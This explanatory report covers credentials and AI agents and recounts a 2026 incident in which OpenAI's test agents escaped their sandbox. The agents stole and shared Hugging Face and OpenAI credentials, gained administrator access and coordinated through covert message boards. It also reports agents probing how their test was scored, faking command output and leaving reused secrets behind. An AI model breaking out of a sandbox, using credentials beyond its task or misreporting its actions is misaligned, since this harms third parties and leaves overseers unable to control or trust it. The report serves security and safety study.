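# Stolen credentials as a way for AI agents to gain computing power, copies of themselves and wider access

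## What is a credential, and what does it give an AI agent?

A credential is anything that proves to a computer system who is making a request or what they are allowed to do. Passwords are the most familiar kind, but programs mostly use keys and tokens. Credential theft is an old crime, and it works because a thief with a valid password rarely has to break through the system's security.

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so that it can take actions and see their results. Most useful agents carry credentials, which somebody else might steal. An agent can also end up using credentials that nobody meant it to have. OpenAI reported that its own agents did this in July 2026, when they got out of a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Such credentials could give an agent computing power, more running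 copies of itself, or access to systems and data outside its task. Which of these it gets, if any, depends heavily on the credential.

### Who is asking, and what they may do

A system that controls access to something makes two decisions about a request. Authentication establishes who is asking, and authorisation determines what that person or program may do. For example, when an employee types a password into a payroll system, the system authenticates them by checking the password against their account. It then looks up whether the account is authorised only to view salaries or also to change them.

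NIST's *Glossary*, part of the digital identity guidelines of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines authentication as proving "possession and control" of something tied to an account, such as a password or a security device. A password check doesn't establish who is typing, so an intruder who uses this credential after stealing it gets the same permissions as its owner, and the log shows the owner's name.

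A second check, such as a code sent to the owner's phone, makes a stolen password less useful. Programs usually have no second check because no person is there to complete it. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of standards and technology for identifying agents, notes that an agent has no biometric trait, such as a fingerprint, to anchor its identity, and that copies of an API key or a saved model are cryptographically identical. The NIST guidelines define a "subject" as a natural person, so they were not written with agents in mind.

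### The main kinds of credential

NIST formally defines a credential as a record that ties an identity to whatever the owner uses to prove it. Most security writing, including NIST's own on agents, uses the word more loosely to mean the secret used to prove identity, which is the more useful sense here.

A password is a string of characters that a person can remember. NIST classes such secrets as long-term, meaning that a thief can normally impersonate the owner until someone resets the password by hand.

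An API key does a similar job for programs. (An API, or application programming interface, is the part of an online service that other programs connect to.) The key is a long secret string that the program sends with each request, and the service usually charges the use to the key's owner. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) calls such keys bearer secrets, for which "possession suffices", so the service cannot distinguish the intended agent from a hijacked one that sends the same key. *Back to the Future*, a NIST blog post by two of the agency's security specialists, adds that API keys tend to open a whole service rather than only the part a program needs, though many providers let an owner restrict a key to certain functions.

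Tokens are credentials that a system issues, often for a limited time and a limited set of actions. Usually, a central identity service checks the user once and gives the user's software a token, which the software then presents to other services. *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025) distinguishes identity tokens, which carry information about who the user is, from access tokens, which open a particular resource. Software may also hold a refresh token, which it exchanges for new tokens when the old ones expire. A stolen access token might stop working within the hour, but a thief with a refresh token can keep renewing access.

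Limits on a token are also less precise than they sound. A token may let its holder send email from an account, but *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* points out that an ordinary permission of this type does not specify the recipient or the task the owner granted it for.

A session is the period of access that follows a successful login. The user's browser stores a secret for the session and sends it with each request, so the user doesn't have to type the password again. Someone who obtains that secret can use the account without entering the password or the code from the user's phone.

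A service account belongs to a program, such as a nightly backup job, instead of a person. The account has credentials, typically a key or a token, but is not itself a credential. In a newer variant, workload identity, the platform that runs a program confirms the program's identity with short-lived credentials. This is an improvement on a key that lasts for years, but it identifies the running program and not the person the program acts for.

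The most powerful secret is the signing key, which a system uses to issue valid tokens. An identity service digitally signs each token with this key, and other services accept any token with a valid signature, often without checking with the issuer. Whoever holds the key can therefore issue new tokens, in principle for any account at any service that trusts it. Galluzzo and Regenscheid compare a failure here to giving attackers the "keys to the kingdom", and they point to past cases. In the SolarWinds compromise, discovered in December 2020, human attackers got past multi-factor checks by forging login statements that services accepted as valid. In another case, foreign attackers used a stolen signing key that should have worked only in a vendor's commercial systems. Because of faulty checks, it also worked on government email, and the attackers stole more than 60,000 emails from one agency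 alone.

### What an agent consists of, and why it holds credentials

An agent is built around a model. In practice, a model is its weights, a very large file of numbers produced by training. Running the model to produce output is called inference, and for large models it takes specialised chips. The industry calls such computing power "compute".

A model by itself only produces output such as text. The harness, ordinary software around the model, gives it instructions, memory and tools. When the model writes a request to use a tool, the harness runs the tool and returns the result, and the model continues from there. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) write in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST concept paper, that this exchange may happen many times in one task. The tools can be quite general. In the environment where OpenAI tested its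 agents, the tools included a command line, Python, a browser and a way to install software.

An agent's parts can run on different machines. With most commercial models, the weights stay on the provider's servers while the harness runs on a customer's laptop or a rented machine, so the harness needs an API key to reach the model. Even an agent with no tools therefore usually depends on one credential, and each tool that connects to a private system tends to add another.

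Agents need additional credentials to do their work. Booth and colleagues list the uses that NIST had in mind for a demonstration project: agents that manage calendars and draft policy documents, agents that analyse security data and act on it, and agents that develop and deploy software. All of these need access to somebody's calendar, logs or code. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, relies mainly on OAuth, an older standard that lets an owner delegate limited access with a token. In joint guidance issued in May 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and agencies in four other countries observed that organisations were increasingly building agents into mission-critical environments (CISA, 2026).

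People often give agents access in more careless ways than delegation by token. According to NIST, it has quickly become common for people to share their personal or work passwords with agents, and a long-lived API key is often the fastest way to get a prototype running. Others run the agent on their own computer under their own user account, so the agent can do whatever they can do and the logs do not distinguish between the two. Keys and tokens are then left unprotected in configuration files and logs. NIST bases this account on public comments and talks with industry, and gives no figures for how common each practice is. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) argues for keeping agents' keys in hardware instead, and its description of current practice, in which agents get "ambient, exportable, broadly scoped bearer secrets", is consistent with NIST's.

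The standard remedy is least privilege, the rule that a credential should permit only what its task needs. The rule is harder to follow for an agent than for a backup job, because the person who sets up the agent may not know in advance which actions the task will require. Booth and colleagues pose this as an open question.

### Compute, copies and access

Security and AI safety researchers call it resource acquisition when an agent gains compute, money or access beyond what it was given. Self-replication, a narrower term, means that the agent sets up a working copy of its weights and harness on another machine. Self-expansion is a convenient word for growth in compute, running copies or access through an agent's own actions. A credential that provides one of these gains may be useless for the others, although people often discuss them together.

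An API key to a hosted model lets its holder send the model any amount of work, up to the provider's limit, and the provider bills the key's owner. The holder can't copy the model, because its weights stay on the provider's servers, and loses access when the owner cancels the key. Some of these keys are more sensitive than others. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, sorts its data and credentials into four levels of sensitivity. It puts keys to public models on the second-lowest level, and keys to unreleased models, to models without their usual safeguards, or to a model's hidden reasoning one level higher.

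A cloud account lets its user rent machines and install any software on them, including open-weight models, whose developers have published the weights for anyone to download. An agent built on such a model could in principle use a cloud account to start a complete copy of itself, if the account is allowed to rent suitable chips.

An agent built on a closed model could not do the same with the cloud account alone, because its weights are on its developer's servers, which the account gives no access to. It could start a second copy of its harness and connect that to the hosted model with an API key. Whether the result counts as a copy of the agent is partly a matter of definition, but it is very different in practice from a copy with its own weights, because the provider can cut off the second agent as easily as the first.

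Administrator access to an AI developer's own cluster, a group of machines that software manages as one, might give an agent all of these things at once. The cluster contains the chips, and it may also contain the weights unless the developer protects them separately. Large systems also hold many other credentials, so access to one can lead to others. During the July 2026 events, OpenAI's agents also got into OpenAI's internal systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that they were able to read 956 stored secrets there.

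The table shows what each kind of credential could give an agent that holds it. These possibilities follow from how the systems work, but a particular credential's permissions may rule them out.

| Credential | Compute | Running copies | Wider access |
|---|---|---|---|
| API key to a hosted model | Inference, at the owner's expense | Of the harness only; the weights stay with the provider | Usually little beyond the model |
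| Person's password or session | Little, unless the person can rent machines | Unlikely, with the same exception | Mail, files and whatever else the person can open |
| User token for a site that hosts code or models | Some, if the site also runs applications | Depends on the machines the site offers | Private files; sometimes the right to change them |
| Cloud account, or a service account within it | Rented machines, up to the account's limits | Yes, for agents built on open-weight models | Data and secrets stored in the account |
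| Administrator credential for a developer's cluster | The cluster's chips | Possibly even of closed models, if the weights are within reach | Other users' data and credentials |
| Signing key | None directly; whatever the new tokens open | None directly; whatever the new tokens open | Potentially any account at services that trust the key |

A small real example illustrates the row on user tokens. In May 2026, one of OpenAI's agents used a Hugging Face user's token to run a minimal web application on Hugging Face's machines. This gave the agent some computing power, but far too little to run a large model.

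### Theft, exposure, misuse and theft from an agent

News reports tend to group very different events under "AI and stolen credentials". An agent steals a credential when it takes one from a place its owner had protected. OpenAI's agents did this in July 2026 when they extracted credentials from the production systems that run Hugging Face's live service.

An agent can obtain an exposed credential without breaking in, because the owner has left a working key or token where strangers can read it. The agents that got into Hugging Face's production systems had earlier found users' tokens on the public internet. The users had not agreed to this, so the access was still unauthorised, but finding a token on a public page takes much less skill than extracting one from a guarded server.

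Sometimes an agent holds a credential legitimately but uses it in a way nobody intended. OpenAI had given its agents a shared credential for an internal service so that they could install software packages. The agents used it to leave messages for one another. Authentication and authorisation both worked as designed, and the agents did not have to exploit any flaw, because the credential permitted more than its owners had in mind.

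Finally, a human may steal a credential from an agent. In March 2026, an outsider got an API key for public models out of an agent that a METR researcher was running. Such a theft is evidence of how badly people protect agents' keys, but not of whether agents are inclined to take keys themselves. Including it in a count of incidents will overstate the evidence that they are.

It is sometimes hard to tell misuse of granted access from use of an exposed credential. Suppose an agent running on a developer's laptop finds a forgotten key in a configuration file and uses it to finish its task. The developer gave the agent access to the file but probably never thought of the key. Which category fits depends on what the developer meant the agent to be able to do, and often nobody wrote that down.

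## What happened when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face?

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without being told to. They took credentials and copied private data and source code from Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI calls this the first known case of a group of automated agents launching an attack without authorisation.

Most of what is public comes from three accounts. Hugging Face published the first, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), on 16 July, when it knew that AI agents had broken in but not whose they were. OpenAI released a technical report on 26 August that mainly covers which systems the agents reached. On the same day, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They had worked at OpenAI's offices and studied how the agents behaved. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt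 is chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation.

### ExploitGym and the missing safeguards

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. Each task names a weakness in a target program, and the agent has to break in through it and bring back a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. The instructions made it clear that no other route would count.

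Many of the tasks are probably impossible, because the named weakness does not let anyone reach the flag. The test's creators estimate that this is true of roughly 30–40% of the target programs, according to Wijk and colleagues. Of the 898 tasks, OpenAI found 198 that none of its models had ever solved. When agents later began discussing their tasks with one another, 93% of the tasks they discussed were among those 198.

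OpenAI's products normally run with classifiers, separate programs that detect and block dangerous cybersecurity requests. OpenAI turned these off for ExploitGym because it wanted to measure the most its models could do, and even a capable model will score badly if it keeps getting blocked. The agents also ran without the standing instructions that OpenAI gives its products, and without "auto-review", in which a second model checks risky actions before they happen.

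These omissions seem to have made the agents much more likely to break into outside systems. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often agents taking ExploitGym compromised systems outside the task. With the harness and instructions from its products, the rate fell by more than 99%. The experiments were preliminary and OpenAI ran them itself, but a drop that large suggests that the July behaviour is a poor guide to how often the same models would compromise outside systems in ordinary use.

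In the test environment, OpenAI relied on isolation instead. The agents worked in sandboxes that were supposed to have no direct route to the internet. They still had to install software, so OpenAI let them fetch it from a package server that ran a program called Artifactory inside its own network. All the agents shared this server, which could contact outside websites and turned out to be the weak point.

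### Exposed tokens in May

OpenAI's agents had already used Hugging Face users' tokens two months earlier, in work unrelated to ExploitGym. On 8 May, during training, an agent received a spreadsheet task that depended on files stored online. OpenAI had unintentionally made the task impossible, because the agent had no internet access. The agent tried to reach the internet through the package server and failed. Four days later, another agent that needed a missing protein database file left a note on the server asking other agents to upload it.

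On 13 May, a third agent needed the same file. This one did have some internet access, through a filtered service that OpenAI provided. It reasoned that the file might have come from Hugging Face and searched there with a user's token that was already public.

On 26 May, agents went further. They found six exposed user tokens and used them to create a repository (a store for files) on Hugging Face, then to run the small web application mentioned earlier, which relayed the agents' requests to other websites. Within minutes, an agent used the relay to search Google for the identifier of a file that agents had been trying to download. About 15 minutes later, agents set up a second relay under another user's account.

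OpenAI says it has no evidence that this activity was connected to the July intrusion. But the two may be indirectly linked, because OpenAI's model that later led the intrusion was trained during the same period, when agents could leave one another messages and sometimes reach the internet.

The first system the agents seriously compromised was OpenAI's own package server. On 26 June, agents taking ExploitGym started with their shared credential for installing software and exploited a flaw in the server to get an administrator's token. With the token, they created their own administrator accounts and ran commands on the server for days.

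A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. The staff on call traced the activity to ExploitGym and advised that the test did not need to stop. On 4 July the agents used the server so heavily that it became unavailable, and the resulting investigation uncovered the unauthorised accounts. OpenAI rebuilt the server, stopped giving new runs the shared credential and allowed the tests to resume on 7 July. Those leading the incident response did not yet realise that the agents had been communicating with one another.

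### From exposed tokens to production credentials

OpenAI then launched tens of thousands of agents. At 00:06 UTC on 8 July, less than two days after the rebuilt package server came online, agents reached a public website through it. They did this using another unknown flaw they had found in the server, so they did not need a stolen credential. Later that day they began leaving one another messages on the server again, and the messages soon included credentials.

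On the morning of 9 July, an agent came across a restricted Hugging Face dataset with records of another model's attempts at CyberGym, a test that shares many tasks with ExploitGym. The agent asked on the message board whether anyone had Hugging Face credentials. Wijk and colleagues think the search for credentials began with this request.

About a day later, another agent found working user tokens in a public dataset on Hugging Face and posted them for the other agents. OpenAI counts 14 tokens, all with permission to write to the site, whereas Wijk and colleagues mention two working credentials. Neither account explains the difference, but it probably matters little, because a single token with write permission would have let an agent act as a Hugging Face user.

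These tokens belonged to users and did not give access to Hugging Face's internal systems. For the rest of 10 July, the agents mostly tried things that an ordinary user could try. They asked for access to private datasets, and a few of them received it. They also tried to register new accounts, apparently without success. Hugging Face rejected some of the agents as bots.

That changed at 04:38 UTC on 11 July, when the agent that had found the tokens gained the ability to read files on a production server. The files contained credentials for Hugging Face's live service and its cloud storage. Within half an hour, these credentials were on the message board too.

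The agents had moved from using exposed credentials to stealing protected ones, and hundreds of them dropped other projects to join in. Shortly after 16:00 UTC, one of them ran its own commands on a production server for the first time, which let the agents look for more credentials from the inside.

### How far the agents got

OpenAI reports that the agents ran code on 41 "workers" in the service that processes users' datasets. A worker is one of many running copies of the same server program, and several can share a machine, so the agents may have reached fewer than 41 physical machines. They gained full administrator control of at least one machine.

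They also moved beyond that service. In under 13 hours, they went from running code on a single worker to having administrator-level access across several of Hugging Face's clusters, largely by using each credential to reach the next. The table lists the main credentials they took from Hugging Face's systems and what each gave access to, according to OpenAI.

| Stolen credential | What it opened |
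|---|---|
| Production service and cloud storage credentials | Private dataset contents and cloud storage |
| A worker's service-account token | A second credential, for the tool that manages access to the clusters |
| The credential for that tool | A list of about 54 cluster destinations, and administrator-equivalent access to one cluster |
| Signing material for a storage service | Forged tokens, one of which fetched a 731 MB private file from a user's account |
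| A key to the company's private network | Code repositories that were closed to outside connections |
| A key to the code repositories | Private source code, and the ability to change it |

The "administrator-equivalent" access was at first more limited than the term suggests. In its detailed chronology, OpenAI describes it as read-only access to the cluster's inventory, meaning that the agents could see what was there but not alter it. A few hours later, agents started a program of their own in another connected cluster, with access to the underlying machine. This was more serious because it showed that they could change Hugging Face's computing infrastructure as well as look at it.

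Other credentials gave the agents much less. One agent obtained temporary credentials for a production machine and tried to use them to read the cluster's stored secrets. The attempt failed because the credentials covered only that machine and the work running on it. The agents also collected database credentials, tokens for the company's internal messaging service and dozens of API keys for outside services. OpenAI records that they tested some of these successfully, but they may not have used all the access these credentials offered.

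The agents downloaded four private code repositories. On 13 July they also modified a private repository and proposed a change to Hugging Face's code. The proposal triggered an automatic test that ran the agents' code, but the change never became part of the company's software. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with the public models, datasets or applications on its site, and its checks of its published software found no problems. If the agents had altered a popular model or package, they could have affected many people who download files from the site.

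Hugging Face later published a longer technical timeline, quoted in Pixel Envy's *Hugging Face Publishes a Technical Writeup of the OpenAI Autonomous Exploit*. According to the timeline, the agents were inside the company's infrastructure for roughly two and a half days. It reconstructs about 17,600 of their actions between 9 and 13 July. Most of those actions failed, according to Fortune (2026), but the low success rate mattered little because the agents could replace a failed attempt so quickly. A human team might have found the same weaknesses, but it would have had to choose more carefully which ones to try.

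### What the outside machines and accounts were for

During the intrusion, the agents also controlled resources that belonged to neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face. The most useful was a container (an isolated software environment) that a customer had rented from Modal, a cloud computing company. The customer was running a CyberGym application there and had left it open. Modal's technology chief said anyone on the internet could have used it to run code (quoted in Willison, 2026).

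The agents took administrator control of the container on 9 July. They did not have to steal a credential to get in, and they did not compromise Modal's own platform.

The container gave the agents an ordinary computer with an internet connection. This was more convenient than sending everything through OpenAI's package server, which could make only limited kinds of request, and it helped when Hugging Face blocked connections from OpenAI's machines. The agents used the container to test Hugging Face tokens, send requests to other services and pass the results back. On 12 July they used the stolen key to connect it to Hugging Face's private network. In a passage that Willison reproduces, Hugging Face describes the container as a "control, staging, and egress base", meaning a place to direct the attack, prepare files and send traffic out.

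The second resource was an account at a company that OpenAI calls only "Organization 1", which stores software packages for its customers. The agents found the account's credentials on 9 July in a public archive of pasted text, another case of exposure. Until 13 July they used the account to store responses from other services, additional credentials and files for use in their attacks. OpenAI found no evidence that they affected Organization 1 beyond this account.

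The agents also used Hugging Face for storage. In one case, they encrypted a private archive, split it into five parts and uploaded the parts to a public dataset on the site.

Neither OpenAI nor Wijk and colleagues describe any attempt to run a language model on the Modal container, in the Organization 1 account or on Hugging Face's servers. As far as the two sources show, only ordinary software ran there, carrying out commands from the agents, which were running in OpenAI's tests. The agents gained some computing power but used it for storage, preparation and relaying, and nothing suggests that they were trying to set up copies of themselves.

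Hugging Face's first account described "self-migrating command-and-control". Command-and-control is the security industry's term for the channel through which an attacker sends instructions to machines it has taken over, so the phrase means that this channel moved, though it might sound like a model copying itself from machine to machine.

Neither account mentions an attempt, but that is weaker evidence than a search that found none. Wijk and colleagues searched the agents' transcripts for twelve kinds of behaviour, including tampering with records, deceiving humans and hacking other targets on the way to Hugging Face, but not for running or copying models. They also sorted the agents' messages into 56 kinds of work, where a large shared project to run a model elsewhere would probably have stood out. A brief attempt by a single agent could more easily have been missed.

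### How many agents took part

About 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July, and Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The board carried more than 70,000 messages and files. At the peak, on the afternoon of 11 July, roughly 60% of this traffic was about the attack. Most of the agents that joined the attack were trying to find out how ExploitGym would score them.

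The figure of 700 comes from an AI classifier that counted any activity that clearly helped the attack, such as searching the internet for exposed Hugging Face credentials. Some agents took part only briefly. The number of agents with access to Hugging Face's production systems at any moment was probably much smaller than 700, but nobody has published it.

Each "agent" here is one run of a model on one test task, and OpenAI started every run, so the agents did not multiply. The number of agents on the message board jumped on 10 and 11 July because OpenAI launched new batches, and agents in those batches then found the board. The attack grew as these existing agents were recruited into it.

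The agents ran on two models, and about 95% of them used an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. It was similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI sells. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents. Agents running on it found the exposed tokens and carried out the main chain of intrusions.

GPT-5.6 Sol itself accounted for the other 5% or so. One of its agents ran code on a production worker, and others copied small amounts of private data. The incident therefore can't be attributed entirely to one unusual prototype, although the commercial version of GPT-5.6 Sol has safeguards that these agents lacked.

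### Detection and shutdown

The attack began to fade before anyone at OpenAI knew about it. At around 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the message board stopped running simultaneously, including all eleven that Wijk and colleagues' analysis identified as the most important coordinators. The investigators do not know why, but they suspect that an outside process ended the runs, because the agents had not been discussing any approaching limit.

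Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July, after its monitoring flagged the intrusion. The monitoring uses language models to pick out real threats from routine warnings. The company revoked the stolen credentials, rebuilt the affected machines and got Modal to close off the customer's container. Some agents noted in their reasoning that their keys had stopped working. One posted on the message board that a Hugging Face token was now invalid and that this line of work was over.

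When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, the providers' safeguards blocked its requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it could run on its own machines, and finished the analysis in hours. It says this work would normally take days.

When OpenAI learned of the intrusion from Hugging Face's public disclosure, it did not suspect its own agents. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

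Two days later, OpenAI's security monitoring flagged unusual activity on its own systems. The agents responsible ran on a different internal model and were reusing secrets that earlier agents had left behind. OpenAI began stopping ExploitGym that afternoon. Overnight, its staff removed 22 agent-created administrator accounts and disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages.

The link to Hugging Face emerged on 20 July, when OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among the files in the Organization 1 account. They contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace the credentials, but it had already replaced two of them while responding to its own incident. During its investigation, Hugging Face had also found the Organization 1 account and the name of OpenAI's package server. OpenAI announced its agents' role on 21 July.

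Shutting the models down took longer. By 23 July, OpenAI's teams had reported that every run using the research model's family was off, and the company had locked away the weights. On 25 July it ended all training and inference with the main model and models derived from it. On 29 July it found and shut down another version from the same family that was still in light use. Although all of these models were on OpenAI's own machines, the company needed ten days from the first alert to find the last one. It has acknowledged that some of the earlier signals could have prompted a faster response.

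### What the outside investigators could check

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI, in three visits between 30 July and 16 August. OpenAI had planned for only two. Greenblatt was working under contract to METR at the time, according to the PDF edition of their report. They took no payment, though OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000.

The additional visits gave them much better evidence. On the first two visits, they worked with at most about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen and which covered only a minority of the activity related to the attack. On the third, OpenAI provided about 1,200 transcripts, which it selected with a simple search for agents that had used the message board. Together, the two sets contained about 1,300 different transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning.

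To test how complete this collection was, the investigators drew 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agent that wrote each one. They traced 93 to the exact action and six more to a likely author. They concluded that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board, which is good evidence for their claims about scale and coordination.

The investigators' reading of the transcripts is less certain. The material was far too long for three people to read in six days, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the analysis, even though agents running on that model had joined the attack. The model made mistakes that they did not notice for some time, and they could not rule out that it had misled them deliberately. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had also faked the output of some of their own commands. All the fakes the investigators found were small and obvious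 tests, but a more skilful one would have been harder to spot.

The scope was also narrow. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions about the period from 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the data came from 7 July or later. The investigation did not cover the use of exposed tokens in May, the activity inside OpenAI on 19 July, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. OpenAI could remove any non-public information before publication, although the investigators say they marked any removal that mattered to their conclusions.

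They did not examine how far the agents got into Hugging Face's systems, and they relied on the two companies' timelines for some technical details of the intrusion. OpenAI brought in the security firm CrowdStrike to help validate its main findings, but the figures for workers, clusters and code repositories come from OpenAI itself, whose agents carried out the attack.

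## How can one agent come to use another agent's access?

Once one of the agents that attacked Hugging Face had a working credential, many others could use it. A key that agents stole from OpenAI's package server was still useful to a different model six days later.

A developer may give many agents the same credential, or one agent may deliberately give a credential to another. A helper agent may inherit the permissions of the agent that started it, and later agents may find secrets that earlier ones left in storage. An agent that holds no credential can also get a program with the necessary permissions to act on its behalf.

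### One credential for many agents

Many of OpenAI's research runs used the same credential for the package server. The server can't distinguish between agents that share a credential, and each agent can do whatever any other learns to do with it. Wijk and colleagues add that the server did not keep its users' activity separate. Agents could see what others were fetching before any of them had sent a message, which is how some noticed that other agents were using the server.

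Agents also used more powerful access that other agents had obtained. OpenAI reports that one agent got an administrator's token on 26 June, and a different agent used it to create a permanent account on the server. Within 25 minutes of the first agent getting the token, agents had set up two administrator accounts, which would keep working after the token expired.

Withdrawing the shared credential in early July closed one route to administrator rights. But the minimal permissions agents needed to install packages still let them create folders on the server, and they used the folder names as messages. On 9 July they also got the server to issue them access tokens valid for a year, though these did not make them administrators.

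### The message board as a store of credentials

The message board let agents hand over access on purpose. Early on 9 July, an agent posted an API key for CyberGym along with instructions for getting into the open container on Modal. About five hours later, agents were running code in that container. The Hugging Face users' tokens and then the company's production credentials followed over the next two days.

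An agent that read the board could use a credential without knowing how to steal one. For example, an agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol took a production credential that another agent had posted and used it to read ten protected rows of a dataset. Agents also shared secrets outside the board. They took stored secrets from one of Hugging Face's clusters and left them in a public place, where agents from other test runs downloaded and decrypted them.

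Sometimes an agent handed over its whole project. The agent that started the main message board was running short of budget when a new agent with the same task and a much larger budget introduced itself. The first agent sent the new one a compressed file of notes and findings. The new agent went on to direct hundreds of agents. Wijk and colleagues traced the work of 30 randomly chosen agents and found that nine had received assignments that originated with the new agent.

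The agents also developed rules that let an agent post a "hold" to stop others from touching something, or a "veto" against a proposal. One agent found email credentials in the Modal container and asked the board whether it could write to the owner of a private dataset. Another agent vetoed this as social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access), and the first agent dropped the idea. In a different case, an agent with credentials for a cloud service saw that nobody had posted a hold on them and concluded that it was free to find out what they gave access to. Both agents looked to their peers for permission that only the credentials' owners could give.

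### What a helper agent inherits

Many agents can start helpers, often called subagents, and give each one part of a task. OpenAI trains its most capable models to do this with a dedicated collaboration tool. What a helper can access depends on the harness. If it runs in the same environment as the agent that started it, it can usually read the same files and use the same keys, even when its part of the task needs few of them.

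Suppose an agent with access to a company's email and accounts starts a helper to summarise one conversation. If the helper inherits all of that access, it could also send emails or read the accounts. The harness could give the helper a narrower credential, but least privilege is even harder to apply here because the main agent may not decide how to divide the task until it has started work.

OpenAI does not trace any of the July intrusions to inherited permissions. Agents inherit permissions because of how people build these systems, but the July events are much better evidence for the dangers of shared credentials and deliberate hand-overs.

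### The confused deputy problem

In computer security, a "confused deputy" is a program that is led to use its permissions for someone who lacks them. In the textbook example, a compiler (a program that turns source code into working software) has permission to write to a computer's billing records. A user without that permission tells the compiler to save its output under the name of the billing file, and the compiler overwrites the records. This works because the computer checks the compiler's permission to write to the file when it should check the user's.

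Agents are at particular risk of becoming confused deputies, because they often have broad permissions and take instructions in ordinary language, which can be hidden in the material they are working on. *The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025) tested eighteen language models against attacks of this general type, using agents that had an ordinary user's permissions on a computer. In one version, the attacker only has to alter a document that the agent may consult and wait for it to come up while the agent is helping an honest user.

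The deputy can be a server rather than an agent. From 26 May, agents without internet access got OpenAI's package server to make web requests for them. They had no credential for the internet and did not need one, because the outside websites received requests only from the server. OpenAI does not call this a confused deputy, but it fits the definition closely. Something similar happened on 11 July, when Hugging Face's production server processed a file that an agent had uploaded and included the server's own secrets in the result.

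In most of the cooperation on the message board, the agents knew whom they were helping and chose to help. But the board did not verify names, so an agent could act on an instruction posted under the wrong name. On 13 July, one agent admitted that it had accidentally posted under another's name and set off an action that nobody wanted.

The agents responded by making their own signing keys, so that others could check who had written a message. By the end of that day, at least 19 agents had published the matching public keys, which anyone could use to check a signature, and had signed 429 messages. Signatures only helped if the reader checked them, and Wijk and colleagues found an agent that apparently acted on a signed message without doing so.

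### Routers that see other people's credentials

An agent's requests may also pass through a router, a service that forwards them to one of several model providers and returns the answers. Developers use routers to get lower prices, reach several providers with one key, or use models that are hard to buy in their country. A router can read everything that passes through it, including any password or key in the agent's instructions or in files the agent has opened.

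In *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) studied how often routers abuse this position. They bought access to 28 paid routers and collected 400 free ones. They sent a coding agent's traffic through each, along with decoy credentials whose later use they could detect.

Seventeen of the free routers led to someone using a decoy credential for AWS, Amazon's cloud service. One took cryptocurrency from a decoy wallet. The loss was under $50, according to *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (2026), a blog post that goes through the full paper. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) puts the number of routers abusing credentials at 18, apparently by adding the one that took cryptocurrency to the 17. Nine routers, one of them paid, changed the model's answers so that the agent would run malicious code.

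The researchers then looked at how an honest router can come to expose credentials. They deliberately leaked one of their own OpenAI API keys in places where router operators meet. Strangers used it to generate 100 million tokens (the small chunks of text that providers bill for, not access tokens), exposing more than seven sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

In a second experiment, the researchers set up weakly protected routers as decoys and waited for other services to send traffic through them. The decoys received traffic from 440 Codex sessions, which contained 99 different credentials. In 401 of those sessions, the agent could run commands without a person approving each one. The sessions covered 398 projects or machines, according to Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer*.

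These sessions belonged to real users, who probably did not know that their traffic was reaching the decoys. A request can pass through several routers in turn, and the user chooses only the first. Anyone who controls a later router can see the same credentials.

The 99 credentials can't be used to estimate a general rate of exposure, because the researchers saw only the traffic that reached their decoys. Most of the routers came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, and the study excluded routers that large companies run for themselves. The study also measured theft from agents rather than theft by agents. Still, it shows that an agent controlling a busy router could collect other agents' access without breaking into their machines.

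### Secrets left behind, and the run of 19 July

A secret is hard to remove once an agent has handled it. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) describes how a single key given to an agent can end up in its conversation history, logs, long-term memory, error messages and the code it writes. All of these copies may exist before the agent first uses the key. Other agents that can read one of these copies may be able to use the key long after the first agent has finished.

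This happened at OpenAI. On 13 July, agents ran their own code on the package server and stole its signing key, which they used to issue themselves an administrator's token. They also left an encrypted copy of the key in the server's storage, along with code for making new tokens and everything needed to decrypt the key. Anyone who could reach that part of the storage could read its contents without logging in.

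On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found this material. They decrypted the key and issued themselves a new administrator's token, which the server accepted. The model belonged to the same family as Astra, OpenAI's next model, but had gone through different later-stage training. Its agents had not stolen the key. Their case best fits the category of exposed credentials, although earlier agents, not the owner, had left the secret in the open.

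The agents moved from the package server to the connected cloud cluster and became its administrators. They obtained tokens for the service that stores OpenAI's secrets, the service that manages identities in its cloud, and the system that automatically builds and tests software. The 956 secrets that agents read that day included credentials for the company's security monitoring tool.

The agents also created infrastructure in OpenAI's cloud. They started a container with access to the underlying machine and set up load balancers, which receive traffic from the internet and distribute it among machines. OpenAI says the load balancers may have exposed a limited part of its internal systems to the internet. OpenAI does not report that the agents ran a model on any of this infrastructure.

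In a separate test run that day, agents used a publicly known flaw to take control of the machine they were running on. OpenAI does not say that those agents relied on secrets left by earlier runs, so the two incidents should not be counted as one example of inherited access.

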